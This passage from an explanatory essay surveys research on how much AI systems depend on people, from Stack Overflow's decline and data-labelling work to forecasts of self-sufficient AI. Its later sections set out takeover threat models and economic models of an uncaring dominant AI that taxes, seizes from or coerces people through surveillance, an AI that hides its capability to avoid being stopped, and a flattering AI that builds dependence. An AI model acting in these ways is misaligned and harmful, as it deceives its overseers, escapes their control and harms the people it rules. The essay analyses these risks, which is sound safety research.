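The exact threshold has no practical meaning, because Oberman chose the numbers for illustration and a "round" has no fixed length. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own. But it may be too optimistic in assuming that building reliance lowers approval at first. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted a flattering AI model 6–9% more than a non-flattering one. If flattery also wins approval immediately, even an adviser with no patience would gain by using it.

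Oberman considers two safeguards. A cap on reliance limits how much control the person can still lose. Giving the AI a short enough memory removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither reverses the effects of past advice, and both can make the AI less useful. A company might also lose customers by wiping its chatbot's memory, since some of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt closer to a companion that remembered details of their lives.

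### Forums and publishers

Much of the knowledge in AI models comes from text that people wrote for each other. Programmers answer each other's questions for free on the website Stack Overflow, but they now ask AI models many of the questions they would once have posted there. They usually get a faster answer, but they leave less public writing for anyone to learn from.

Activity on the site fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to research cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined which questions disappeared, using more than two million posts from 2020 to 2025. They had an AI classify a sample of questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions made up about 33% of the sample before ChatGPT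 and about 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. (These are shares, so they don't show that people asked more advanced questions.)

The loss of easy questions was mostly in popular topics, where the models had the most text to learn from. Han and colleagues found no similar shift in the mix of topics between 2019 and 2022, which makes AI a more likely cause than an existing trend.

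AI does not explain every decline, however. On a sister site for developers who use the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. But *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) notes that questions had already fallen by 64% during a cryptocurrency downturn in 2018–2020, and that another downturn coincided with the arrival of AI assistants. In some places, people kept asking each other questions. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities whose questions a chatbot could answer with other communities, and ruled out a fall of more than 3.4% after ChatGPT's launch.

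News publishers and other website owners worry about losing visitors. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary and in 15% of those that did not. Searches that produce a summary tend to differ from others, so the summary may not account for the whole gap. Google called the study's method flawed.

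AI companies also copy many more pages from websites than they send visitors in return. The internet company Cloudflare reported that in June 2025 Google's crawler, the program that collects web pages, visited Cloudflare customers' sites 14 times for every visitor Google sent them. The figure was about 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. These ratios somewhat overstate the imbalance because some visits from AI apps cannot be traced to their source.

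AI companies will want new text in future, but a company that protected the people who write it would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. Suppose ten AI companies learn from one forum, and any of them could send it more readers at a cost of $3 million a year. Each company that did so would keep the forum livelier, which would be worth $1 million a year to each of the ten. A company acting alone would spend $3 million to gain $1 million, but if all ten acted, each would gain $10 million for the same $3 million. Strains of a parasite that share a host face the same problem (condition 4).

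A licence can make an AI company pay for what it uses. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Stack Overflow also signed an agreement with OpenAI that year, although volunteers had written the site's answers. Some volunteers tried to delete their answers in protest, but the site restored them and suspended some of the protesters. A licence like this gives a website's owner a reason to keep it running but may give the writers no reason to keep contributing. Small sites also have little to bargain with, because an AI company can usually find similar text elsewhere.

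In July 2025, Cloudflare tried to give smaller sites more bargaining power. It began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites and let some publishers charge crawlers for each page they collected. Charging works only if crawlers identify themselves and their owners want the page enough to pay. But Google used the same crawler for its search engine and its AI summaries, so a publisher that blocked it would have disappeared from search results.

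The largest payment came from a lawsuit over books, which Anthropic settled in 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book before legal fees. The settlement covered roughly 500,000 books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. It required the company to destroy the pirated files but did not create a continuing payment for writers. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission or payment. Under that ruling, a company can buy one second-hand copy of a novel, scan it and train on it without paying the author anything.

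### People paid to teach the models

AI companies can replace some human writing with automatic tests. A computer can check whether a program runs, so a model can learn to code partly by trial and error. A financial analysis or an advertisement has no such test, and AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed standards for good work. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes this work.

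A writer the article calls Katya had moved from journalism into marketing, and AI then automated much of her marketing work. She joined Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, and wrote sample questions, ideal answers and marking criteria. She liked the work and thought the pay was good. Two days after she started, Mercor paused the project, and a few days later a manager cancelled it. She had been saving for the rent on a flat. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, and the briefing was 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

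Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. AI developers need such people as a group but can drop any one of them. Some still earn a great deal. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The companies had a use for both Katya and the lawyers, but lawyers can turn down a bad offer because other clients will pay them well. Many people who do this work have fewer choices. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists underemployed writers, professionals facing layoffs and recent graduates among them.

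Experts' high pay today may not last, because AI companies can keep using what an expert has taught their models. If a lawyer spends ten hours writing a marking standard at $400 an hour, the company pays $4,000 once and can also use the standard to train later models. Treating the lawyer badly afterwards does not reduce the standard's value (condition 2). The company still needs experts for new tasks, but if AI also takes over ordinary legal work, lawyers will have fewer well-paid alternatives.

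Conditions are often worse for people who do more routine work. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by the Communications Workers of America, American data workers describe low wages, unpaid training and suddenly losing access to work, though they also value its flexibility. The publisher is a trade union with an interest in the subject, but Katya's account of Mercor also describes work ending without warning.

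Some companies have cut jobs rating and labelling data while asking for greater expertise. In September 2025 Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had dismissed more than 200 people who rated and improved AI answers, some of whom had advanced degrees. Internal documents suggested that the company was using human ratings to train a system to rate answers automatically. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for their employees' working conditions. The same month, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 people who labelled data and graded answers, most of them generalists, and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold.

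## How long AI will need people

AI companies can already drop individual writers and data workers, but AI systems still depend on people as a class (condition 1), mostly for physical work. If everyone stopped working tomorrow, something else would have to do these jobs:

1. Run the power plants and repair the grid.
2. Maintain data centres and the cables that connect them.
3. Mine raw materials, such as the very pure quartz that becomes silicon.
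4. Turn the silicon into wafers and etch chips onto them.
5. Build and mend the robots that would do all this in place of people.
6. Supply know-how that nobody has written down.

The last two jobs make the others hard to hand over. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, estimates that an AI chip lasts about five to seven years. Only a few companies can do each step of making a new one, and their engineers learn much of what they know through apprenticeship.

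### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone to forecast. The test is whether "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died. An AI that could run a power plant does not count if people still run the plants. Cotra thought such AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

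That June, the magazine Asterisk published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%. His median forecast was fifty years.

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer to spread than people expect. Six years earlier he wrote about small delivery robots that seemed to work well and to be ready to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to move faster because they face little regulation and would profit from automating their own work. She doubts that adoption would lag the technology by more than a couple of years.

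They also disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their "brains", which are improving quickly, while Lee points to their bodies, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it.

Robot hands have become much cheaper. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, reports that a well-known research hand costs over $100,000, while a newer one with 22 independently driven joints costs about $6,500. But Pei found little evidence on how long such hands last. One maker claims more than 300,000 grasps. At one grasp every ten seconds, 300,000 grasps would take about 104 eight-hour shifts. A human hand lasts for decades and can heal from cuts.

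Tesla has run into the same problem with its Optimus robot. In October 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the hands, the AI and the robot's durability all still needed work (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). One aim was a robot that did not wear out after a month of use.

### How many robots, and how long they last

Lee said in the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong. The number is rising rapidly. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm IDC that makers shipped close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. The year's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to figures from another firm, Counterpoint (Vedomosti, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили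 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026).

Most of these robots do not yet replace workers. IDC estimates that about 70% of those shipped in the first half of the year went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data, and about 30% went into real work, up from 16% in 2025. The jobs they do are narrow. At one warehouse in Georgia, robots called Digit have moved more than 100,000 plastic crates, which is few for a large distribution centre. GXO, which runs the warehouse, plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids from another maker over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

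Lee thinks a working prototype would have to lead to something like 100 million or a billion robots. If makers ship 50,000 in 2026 and double their output every year, they will have shipped 100 million in total by 2036, which fits Cotra's forecast. IDC expects shipments of more than 750,000 a year by 2030, close to that pace. If output grows by 50% a year instead, the total will reach 100 million in 2043.

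Durability matters more than these totals suggest. If 100 million robots last ten years, their owners must replace 10 million a year, at a cost of about $300 billion at this year's average price of $29,600. If the robots last only a month, they must replace 1.2 billion a year for about $36 trillion, nearly a third of what the world produces. So the evidence since June supports Cotra on numbers and Lee on repair, and Lee's point seems more important for now.

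Cheaper machines may also keep people in work for longer. Lee expects companies to prefer specialised robots, bolted to a factory floor, that do 95–99% of a job, and to hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to the robot and repairing it when it breaks.

The other dispute is about know-how. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this work, because chip factories cannot keep up with demand and automating them would be profitable. A sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error, as a new engineer does.

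Both forecasts are guesses, and Lee more or less says so about his own. Cotra's also includes a path that robot statistics would not capture, in which very capable AI skips humanoid robots and invents small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doubts that even a very intelligent AI could develop such technology quickly.

### People with cameras and earpieces

AI could need far fewer people long before it needs none. Cotra asked Lee about a population of AIs that relied on a thousand unskilled workers, each wearing a camera and an earpiece. The AIs would see what the workers saw and tell them what to do, so the workers wouldn't need to understand chip making. Lee agreed that, if people were willing, AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything.

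Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people AI would need. Cotra meant that millions of robots would do most of the physical work, with thousands of people filling the gaps. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people, and would not rule out more, because the gaps are spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people, and would like someone to measure the number and track it as it shrinks.

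The number of workers matters because the restraint argument applies only to the people the AI needs. Forty million workers would be about 0.5% of humanity. The AI would have no economic reason to look after anyone else, except perhaps the workers' families.

Together, the workers could stop everything, since a mine that is 99% automated still shuts down without people to do the last 1% of the work. But the earpiece would make each of them easy to replace (condition 5). A technician with twenty years of experience can bargain because nobody else knows how to fix the machine. If the AI knows how, almost anyone with working hands could take over within a day, and billions of unemployed people would be available.

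Surveillance would further weaken the workers an AI needed. Enslaved people and serfs could often work slowly or break tools unnoticed, but an AI that watched every movement could spot this at once. It could also overhear workers planning a strike. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers use more force when labour is valuable and workers have nowhere to go, and constant surveillance would also make force cheaper.

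An AI could also pay people instead of forcing them to work. If it needed just 5,000 people, it could pay each of them $1 million a year for a total of $5 billion, a trivial sum for something that ran the world economy. They might live very well. But Cotra worries that a takeover becomes easier once an AI needs only a few thousand people, because it could coerce them or they might help it willingly. Lee hopes that people would refuse to live this way. Their ability to refuse would depend on who controlled their food and shelter.

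### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

AI Impacts applies the restraint argument to extinction. It argues that for an AI in a world like ours, "Murdering all humans is suicide", because if everyone died suddenly, the grid would fail, the chips would wear out and nothing would replace them.

AI Impacts argues that even if an AI expected to work out how to run everything itself, it could not be sure without practising, and that people would notice it practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI might instead force or persuade people with the skills it needs to work for it until it had learned those skills, but it would need nearly all of them, and they are scattered across the world.

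The argument depends on the AI caring about its own long-term survival. AI Impacts accepts this, and notes that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seek power and kill people.

Even if all this is right, it only gives an AI a reason to put off acting against people until it no longer needs them. A reader of the AI Impacts post objected that AI will obviously need people for some time, and that the interesting question is how long. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that first gains control of one country through human figureheads and then builds robots that can build more robots. The AI needs people throughout this period but not afterwards.

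Patience makes the problem worse. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 a year loses only about 14% of the value of its goal by waiting fifteen years. The long-term outlook that stops it from destroying its own supply chain therefore also lets it wait for a better one with little loss. The delay helps people if they use it to find out what the AI wants or to keep control of the grid and chip factories. It also matters whether the AI becomes independent of people suddenly or gradually, which is a parameter in Mohseni's model, described in the next section.

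### Comparative advantage and wages

Some economists think comparative advantage could let people keep good jobs even after AI became better than them at everything.

Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, uses the example of an AI that is five times as good a doctor as a human to explain why patients might still hire the human. Adapting his numbers slightly, suppose that one unit of computing can either treat five patients in an hour or do engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor treats one patient an hour and cannot do the engineering. Using the computing on patients gives up $2,000 of engineering, or $400 per patient, so anyone who needs treatment does better to hire the human at any fee below $400.

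This works because computing is scarce and people do not use any. Technologists often tell Smith that computing will become so cheap that the argument no longer holds. He replies that a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for AI, so using it to treat patients would always mean giving up something valuable. People who are rich enough might also pay $300 for a haircut without thinking about it.

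Smith allows an exception, which he stressed when he republished the essay in 2026. People do not need computing, but they need energy and land, and so does AI. If owners of AI could turn more energy into more computing without limit, they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. Suppose a worker produces $50 of goods a day and lives on food, land and energy that cost $30. If an AI can use the same land and energy to produce $200 of goods, the price of that land and energy will rise towards $200 and the worker will no longer be able to afford them. The worker still has a comparative advantage in something, but cannot earn enough from it to live.

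In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, objects to the theory itself. He points out that the usual arithmetic rests on the assumption that both sides go on existing. Europeans who reached the Americas could have gained by trading with the people there, but they often gained more by taking the land.

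Smith thinks the difficulty of building chip factories, rather than energy, may limit AI. He also thinks governments would step in before people starved, and he advocates some limit on the energy and land that data centres can use. This is reasonable if people still control governments and own the AI, as Smith assumes. It is much less reassuring if an AI is dominant, because nobody could impose the limit.

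Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages if AI can eventually do every kind of work and computing keeps growing. The economist Pascual Restrepo finds that pay settles at or below the cost of the computing that could replace the worker:

highest wage = value of a unit of computing × units needed to do the worker's job

In the doctor's case this is $2,000 × 1/5 = $400. If computing became so plentiful that the next unit could do only $100 worth of engineering, the most a doctor could charge would fall to $20. In Restrepo's model, the value of computing settles at a fixed level above zero, rather than continuing to rise as Smith suggests, and wages settle with it.

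Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. In the proof, some workers hypothetically move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they could earn more there, leaving them in the AI economy would be wasteful, and competitive markets would not produce that waste. The guarantee depends on workers being able to leave for such a zone, and Restrepo notes that it can fail if the zone has to compete with AI for land or energy. People could not rely on it if a dominant AI would not let them leave.

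In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh model an economy in which AI takes over the last human tasks within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete, because people lose the extra pay they earned for doing what machines could not. If automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, wages collapse but later recover because some tasks remain unautomated for a long time. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a race between automation, which lowers wages, and investment in machines, which raises them by making the remaining human work more productive.

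Wages are also a poor measure of how much the economy needs workers. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of computing. If the economy has another 100 units of actual computing, people produce half of its output. If computing grows to 9,900 units, people produce only 1%, although they do the same work for the same pay. A general strike would halve output in the first case and cut it by 1% in the second. So the intelligence curse could set in even if nobody's pay fell.

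### Horses and chickens

American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. As tractors and lorries took over their work, farmers bred fewer replacements and sent many of the animals to slaughter. According to Smith, this happened because the land and human effort that went into keeping horses had become more valuable elsewhere. He sees the same danger in a contest over energy.

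*On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that the horses that remain are mostly for riding and sport. Many of them probably live better than the ones that pulled ploughs. People now keep horses because they like them, not because they need the work done, and that motive supports far fewer horses.

Broiler chickens, which are raised for meat, show what can happen when the need lasts. People slaughter more than 70 billion of them a year, including more than 9 billion in the United States. Nothing has replaced them on a large scale, and their numbers have grown enormously, so measured by survival as a species, they have done better than almost any other bird.

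Each broiler lives for only about six or seven weeks. Breeders have selected for fast growth, and at eight weeks a modern bird can weigh more than four times as much as a 1950s breed given the same feed. Many birds grow too fast for their legs to support them. In a 2008 study of 51,000 broilers on British farms, Toby Knowles and colleagues found that about 28% walked badly and 3% could hardly walk at all, at an average age of 40 days.

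Chicken farmers do show restraint, because a bird that dies early earns them nothing. The great majority of birds survive until slaughter. But farmers need only weight gain, and a lame bird can gain weight. They can also replace a whole flock within weeks. If meat grown in factories ever replaced chickens as tractors replaced horses, chicken numbers would collapse too, mainly because farmers would stop hatching them. It is hard to see this as a loss for the chickens. People already alive when AI stops needing them would be in a different position, because they would still need something to live on.

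## Models of a dominant AI that needs people

Three recent models make an AI the taker. In each, the AI cares little or nothing about people but can still get something from them. Their conclusions differ mainly because they assume different things about what people can still do, such as punish the AI, leave it, stop working for it, or choose which AI systems to repair.

### Trade, tax or seize

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson imagines an AI far more capable than people whose only goal is to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own and produce, and it gives no weight to their welfare. Thompson works through four cases.

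In the first, a government can still punish the AI. The AI decides whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. The AI prefers stealing to buying, and buying to being punished. So it buys only if it expects people to punish a theft, and they will punish one only if that costs them less than putting up with it. Suppose a theft costs people $10 million, but cutting off the AI's electricity would cost them $50 million in lost services. They will leave the power on, so the AI will steal.

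In the second case no government can punish the AI, but equally powerful AIs control the neighbouring territories, and people can move some of their production there. The local AI may then "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. This protects people only if each AI can keep the others from stealing in its territory (condition 4). The neighbour must also take less than the local AI would, or people would gain nothing by moving. Thompson suggests that a neighbour might take less because it wants less zinc or is more benevolent.

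The third case has a single AI and no way out, which makes the AI a version of Olson's settled bandit. It can collect a moderate tax *T* every year. Or it can seize everything once, which brings in *S*, and then collect a smaller amount *s* in each later year, because people who have lost everything have less reason to produce. The choice depends on the discount factor *d*, as it did for an armed group in Congo that could tax a mine or pillage it. The AI does at least as well by taxing if

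*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, the AI taxes if *d* is at least 60/90, or 0.67.

If the AI can use guards and surveillance to get 35 units a year out of people who have lost everything, it taxes only if *d* is at least 60/65, or about 0.92. If force brings in 40 units or more, no amount of patience makes taxing the better choice. Thompson rules this out by assuming that *s* is smaller than *T*, so the model can't be used to show that force would be unprofitable. Caribbean planters and the Congo rubber companies got a great deal of work out of people they left with almost nothing.

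Thompson also applies the model to slavery. A patient AI that owned people would give them food, health care and education if this raised the value of what it could extract over the long run, and would avoid cruelty that lowered that value. This follows from the model, but it gives people no protection from cruelty that raises the value. Thompson adds that a monopolist might limit its own power, for example by fixing its tax rate, to encourage people to produce more. But people would have to believe it would keep to the limit, and nobody in this case is strong enough to enforce it.

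In the fourth case, the AI has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims on them. Thompson borrows the solution from Peter Leeson's research on bandits in late precolonial west central Africa. If people produced a lot, the AI would take it, so they produce only what they need to live on. The AI must then either pay in advance for more or look elsewhere. Suppose the zinc is worth 50 units to the AI, but it must pay one period before delivery, and it could get 30 units by ignoring people. The AI will pay in advance if its discount factor for that period is at least 30/50, or 0.6.

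Thompson says that people's welfare gets worse from each case to the next, but the payoffs do not support this. People who are paid in advance get the full benefit of trade, which the monopolist never gives them. They do better because Thompson lets them withhold their production, which people under the monopolist cannot do. They would lose that option if the AI could force them to work.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. But an AI strong enough to escape every punishment could probably also stop people from leaving, and then only its patience would protect them.

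### Whales and patience

Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. But an owner who cares a great deal about the future can still gain by using up a resource today.

In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973), the mathematician Colin Clark showed how this could happen with whales. Cherfas, who reported on meetings of the International Whaling Commission, could not understand why whalers had nearly destroyed their own livelihood until reading Clark's work. Put simply, "money in the bank grows faster than whales in the sea".

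Suppose one company owns a whale population worth $100 million that grows by 4% a year. It can catch $4 million worth of whales every year forever. If it kills them all and invests the money at 7%, it gets $7 million a year. The company makes more money by killing the whales, even though it has no rivals and may plan centuries ahead.

This result does not always hold, because the last few whales may cost more to find than they are worth. Sinn (1982) showed that, with one further assumption about costs, even a very slow-growing species should not become extinct. Cropper et al. (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, studied a case in which profits do not rise in proportion to the catch. They found that when the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction pays only if the population starts out small.

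An AI could invest what it seized in more chips, robots and power plants. If those investments grow by 10% a year, a unit of zinc invested today becomes worth 1.1 units next year, so a unit next year is worth only 1/1.1 of a unit today. An AI whose own discount factor is 0.99 should then use 0.99/1.1 = 0.90 in Thompson's condition. The table applies this to the two examples above.

| Growth of the AI's other investments | Discount factor to use | Seized people yield 10 (needs 0.67) | Seized people yield 35 (needs 0.92) |
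|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 0.94 | Taxes | Taxes |
| 10% a year | 0.90 | Taxes | Seizes |
| 50% a year | 0.66 | Seizes | Seizes |

These figures assume that people's output stays flat. If it grew as fast as the AI's other investments, the two kinds of growth would cancel out and the AI would tax in every row. Seizing things also benefits the AI only if it can reinvest them, as it could with metal, land or energy. People who were scattered and hard to reach might not be worth the effort of robbing, just as the last whales might not be worth hunting. Clark's result therefore shows that a long life is not enough to make an AI leave people alone, especially while its own economy is growing quickly, but it does not show that an AI would ruin them.

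### What people's help is worth

In all four of Thompson's cases the AI wants something that people produce. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, lets this need shrink. (Mutualism is the biologist's term for a relationship that benefits both species.)

In Aydin Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI works at full capacity only if people get enough to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Otherwise it produces only a fraction of the full output from its resources. That fraction, called its independence, ranges from 0, where the AI can do nothing without people, to 1, where it does not need them.

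The model compares people's position with a baseline, which is how well off they were before AI, and a fallback, which is how well off they would be if they and the AI failed to agree. The fallback may be lower than the baseline, because people might lose a fight or the AI might outbid them for land and energy. Bargaining guarantees people only their fallback, so they could willingly accept a deal that left them worse off than if AI had never existed.

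Suppose an AI that doesn't care about people would produce 100 units with all the resources and people's full cooperation. If its independence is 0.6, it can produce 60 without them. It will therefore give up at most 40% of the resources to keep their help. In general, trade can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

independence < 1 − the larger of *h* and *k*

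where *h* is the share of resources that people need to reach their old standard of living, and *k* is the share that keeps them productive. AI makes resources more useful to people as well, so *h* can be well below 1. In Mohseni's main example *h* is one third and *k* is 5%, which puts the limit at 0.67. At an independence of 0.6, the AI can afford to give people up to 40% and they need just over 33%. At 0.7 it can afford only 30%, so no such deal exists.

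This condition does not depend on the AI's capability. If the AI becomes a thousand times as productive, its output rises a thousandfold both with and without people, so the share of output it will give them for their help stays the same. Mohseni proves this within the model. It is an assumption that AI will become more independent of people as it becomes more capable, and the forecasts of self-sufficient AI show how uncertain the timing is.

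People also have some leverage if they could damage the AI in a conflict, since it would give up something to avoid one. This leverage depends on the size of the damage relative to the AI's total output. Losing 10 units matters to an AI that makes 100 but hardly at all to one that makes 10,000. Mohseni assumes that the damage people can do will not grow as fast as the AI's output. It might if people controlled something that all of that output depended on, such as the AI's electricity.

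### Bargaining power and rival suppliers

An AI that depends completely on people may still leave them worse off than before. In the model, bargaining power covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to make binding commitments. An AI with all the bargaining power offers people the smallest share that they will accept and that keeps them working.

In Mohseni's example, suppose that a breakdown in bargaining would leave people half as well off as they were before AI. The AI then needs to offer them only about 13% of the resources, although they need 33% to be as well off as before. If a breakdown would be worse still, the offer can fall to the 5% that keeps them productive, which gives them about 22% of their old welfare. Here condition 6 fails while the other five hold.

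Mohseni traces one possible path along which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all rise. People fall below their baseline once the AI's independence reaches only about 0.34, although a better deal remains possible until 0.67. Mohseni then tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A deal that left both sides above their baselines was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining with an AI that didn't care about people produced one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

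People's share also depends on competition. If the AI can buy the same thing from several identical groups, they undercut each other until each gets only its fallback, however badly the AI needs the supply. Uber's drivers were in a similar position. Competition among AIs helps people because several AIs may bid for their work, but no AI will bid more than the work is worth to it. If independence is 0.9, people's share cannot exceed 10%, however strongly the AIs compete.

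A group that controls something with no substitute can do much better. In another of Mohseni's examples, the 5% of people who control the supply of computing stay above their baseline, without any care from the AI, until its independence passes 0.92. The other 95% already need the AI to care about them a good deal when its independence is 0.5. This gap comes entirely from the assumption that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. When Mohseni made the groups equal in both respects, the majority needed no care from the AI at 0.5.

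### How much the AI would have to care

Once trade can no longer protect people, they depend on the AI's care. Mohseni measures this care by alignment, the share of weight that the AI gives to human welfare rather than to its own goal. Alignment ranges from 0, where the AI gives human welfare no weight, to 1, where it values only human welfare.

Take an AI that is fully independent and has all the bargaining power. It keeps giving people resources for as long as another unit adds more to human welfare than it takes from the AI's own goal, after weighting each. People end up above their baseline only if

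alignment > *K* / (*K* + *w*)

Here *K* is the AI's capability, meaning how much progress it makes towards its own goal per unit of resources. *w* is how much one more unit would add to human welfare when people are at their baseline. In Mohseni's main example, *w* is about 1.1.

At a capability of 10, the required alignment is 10/11.1, or about 0.90. At 1,000 it is about 0.999. The first AI must therefore weight human welfare about nine times as heavily as its own goal, and the second about 900 times as heavily. An alignment of 0.90 does not mean that an AI behaves well 90% of the time, and all these figures depend on the units used for welfare and output. Reducing the AI's bargaining power would not help much, because no form of bargaining lowers the requirement below about 0.84 in the first case or 0.998 in the second.

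The required alignment rises with the AI's capability because Mohseni assumes that the AI's goal is insatiable. A more capable AI gives up more of what it wants with every unit it leaves to people. If the AI could have enough of what it wanted, the required alignment would stop rising.

Growth could also help by making people's resources more productive. Suppose the AI's capability rises from 10 to 1,000 and resources in people's hands also become 100 times as productive. People then need only 0.33% of the resources to match their old standard of living, and the required alignment stays at 0.90. Mohseni accepts this point but doubts that human needs can shrink so far, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

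How quickly the AI becomes independent also matters. In Mohseni's model, people can stop the AI from becoming more capable and independent after a first period. They stop it if they expect a worse deal later, even when both sides could gain by continuing, because they cannot trust a stronger AI to keep promises it made when it was weaker. If independence grows in small steps, people may get several chances to stop it. If it grows suddenly, they get only one, and they may have to base their decision on tests that the AI can manipulate. Mohseni shows that if people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI gains by hiding its ability, provided that it gives up little by hiding and is likely enough to succeed. This is true even of an AI that cares about people, so discovering that an AI had hidden its ability would not show whether it cared about them.

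### When AI systems compete to spread

A caring AI may also lose out to uncaring ones. Mohseni considers AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. If a caring variant leaves a third of its resources to people and an uncaring one leaves them nothing, the uncaring variant spreads faster unless penalties take at least a third of its resources on average. If each penalty takes half of its resources, monitors must catch it at least two thirds of the time to prevent this.

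Lo and Zhao focus on this kind of competition. As the first section described, AI systems in their model gain from helping people only if people direct their support to the lineages of the systems that helped them.

Helpfulness can work as insurance for a dominant AI. A software fault or power failure can hit every copy in an AI lineage at once. If people repair mostly the copies that were helpful, a lineage that sometimes helps will recover better than one that never does. Because growth compounds, a single collapse can cancel out many good periods, so it can be worth giving up a little growth for protection.

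If repair is the only support that people offer, natural selection favours this share of helpful behaviour:

share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/(2*q* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*a*/(2*q* − 1)

A negative result means no helpful behaviour. Here *p* is the chance of a breakdown in each cycle of training and deployment, and *c* is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. Targeting accuracy, *q*, is the chance that people repair a helpful copy, and they repair an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *q*. The AI's ability to repair itself is *a*, measured as a fraction of people's ability to repair it.

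With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.1, the first term is 0.2, which is the 20% limit given earlier. If targeting accuracy is 0.9, the second term subtracts 0.98 × 0.1/0.8, or about 0.12, because humans sometimes repair unhelpful copies too. Selection then favours helpful behaviour only about 8% of the time, even if the AI cannot repair itself. The third term subtracts a further 1.225*a*, so the share reaches zero once the AI's own repair capacity is about 6% of the human one. The share is also zero if targeting accuracy is below about 86%, even for an AI that depends completely on human repair.

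This can happen even if the AI gets no better at repairing itself. If a growing number of copies share the same human repair crews, each copy gets less from people. If the AI's own capacity starts at 1% of the human capacity available to each copy, the helpful share falls to zero by the time there are about six and a half times as many copies.

The 8% also depends on copies in a lineage acting independently, so that some help while others do not. Lo and Zhao consider the opposite extreme, in which all the copies do the same thing in each cycle. Selection then favours either always helping or never helping, and with these numbers it favours never helping. Relying on independence is a serious weakness, since copies of the same model may well behave alike.

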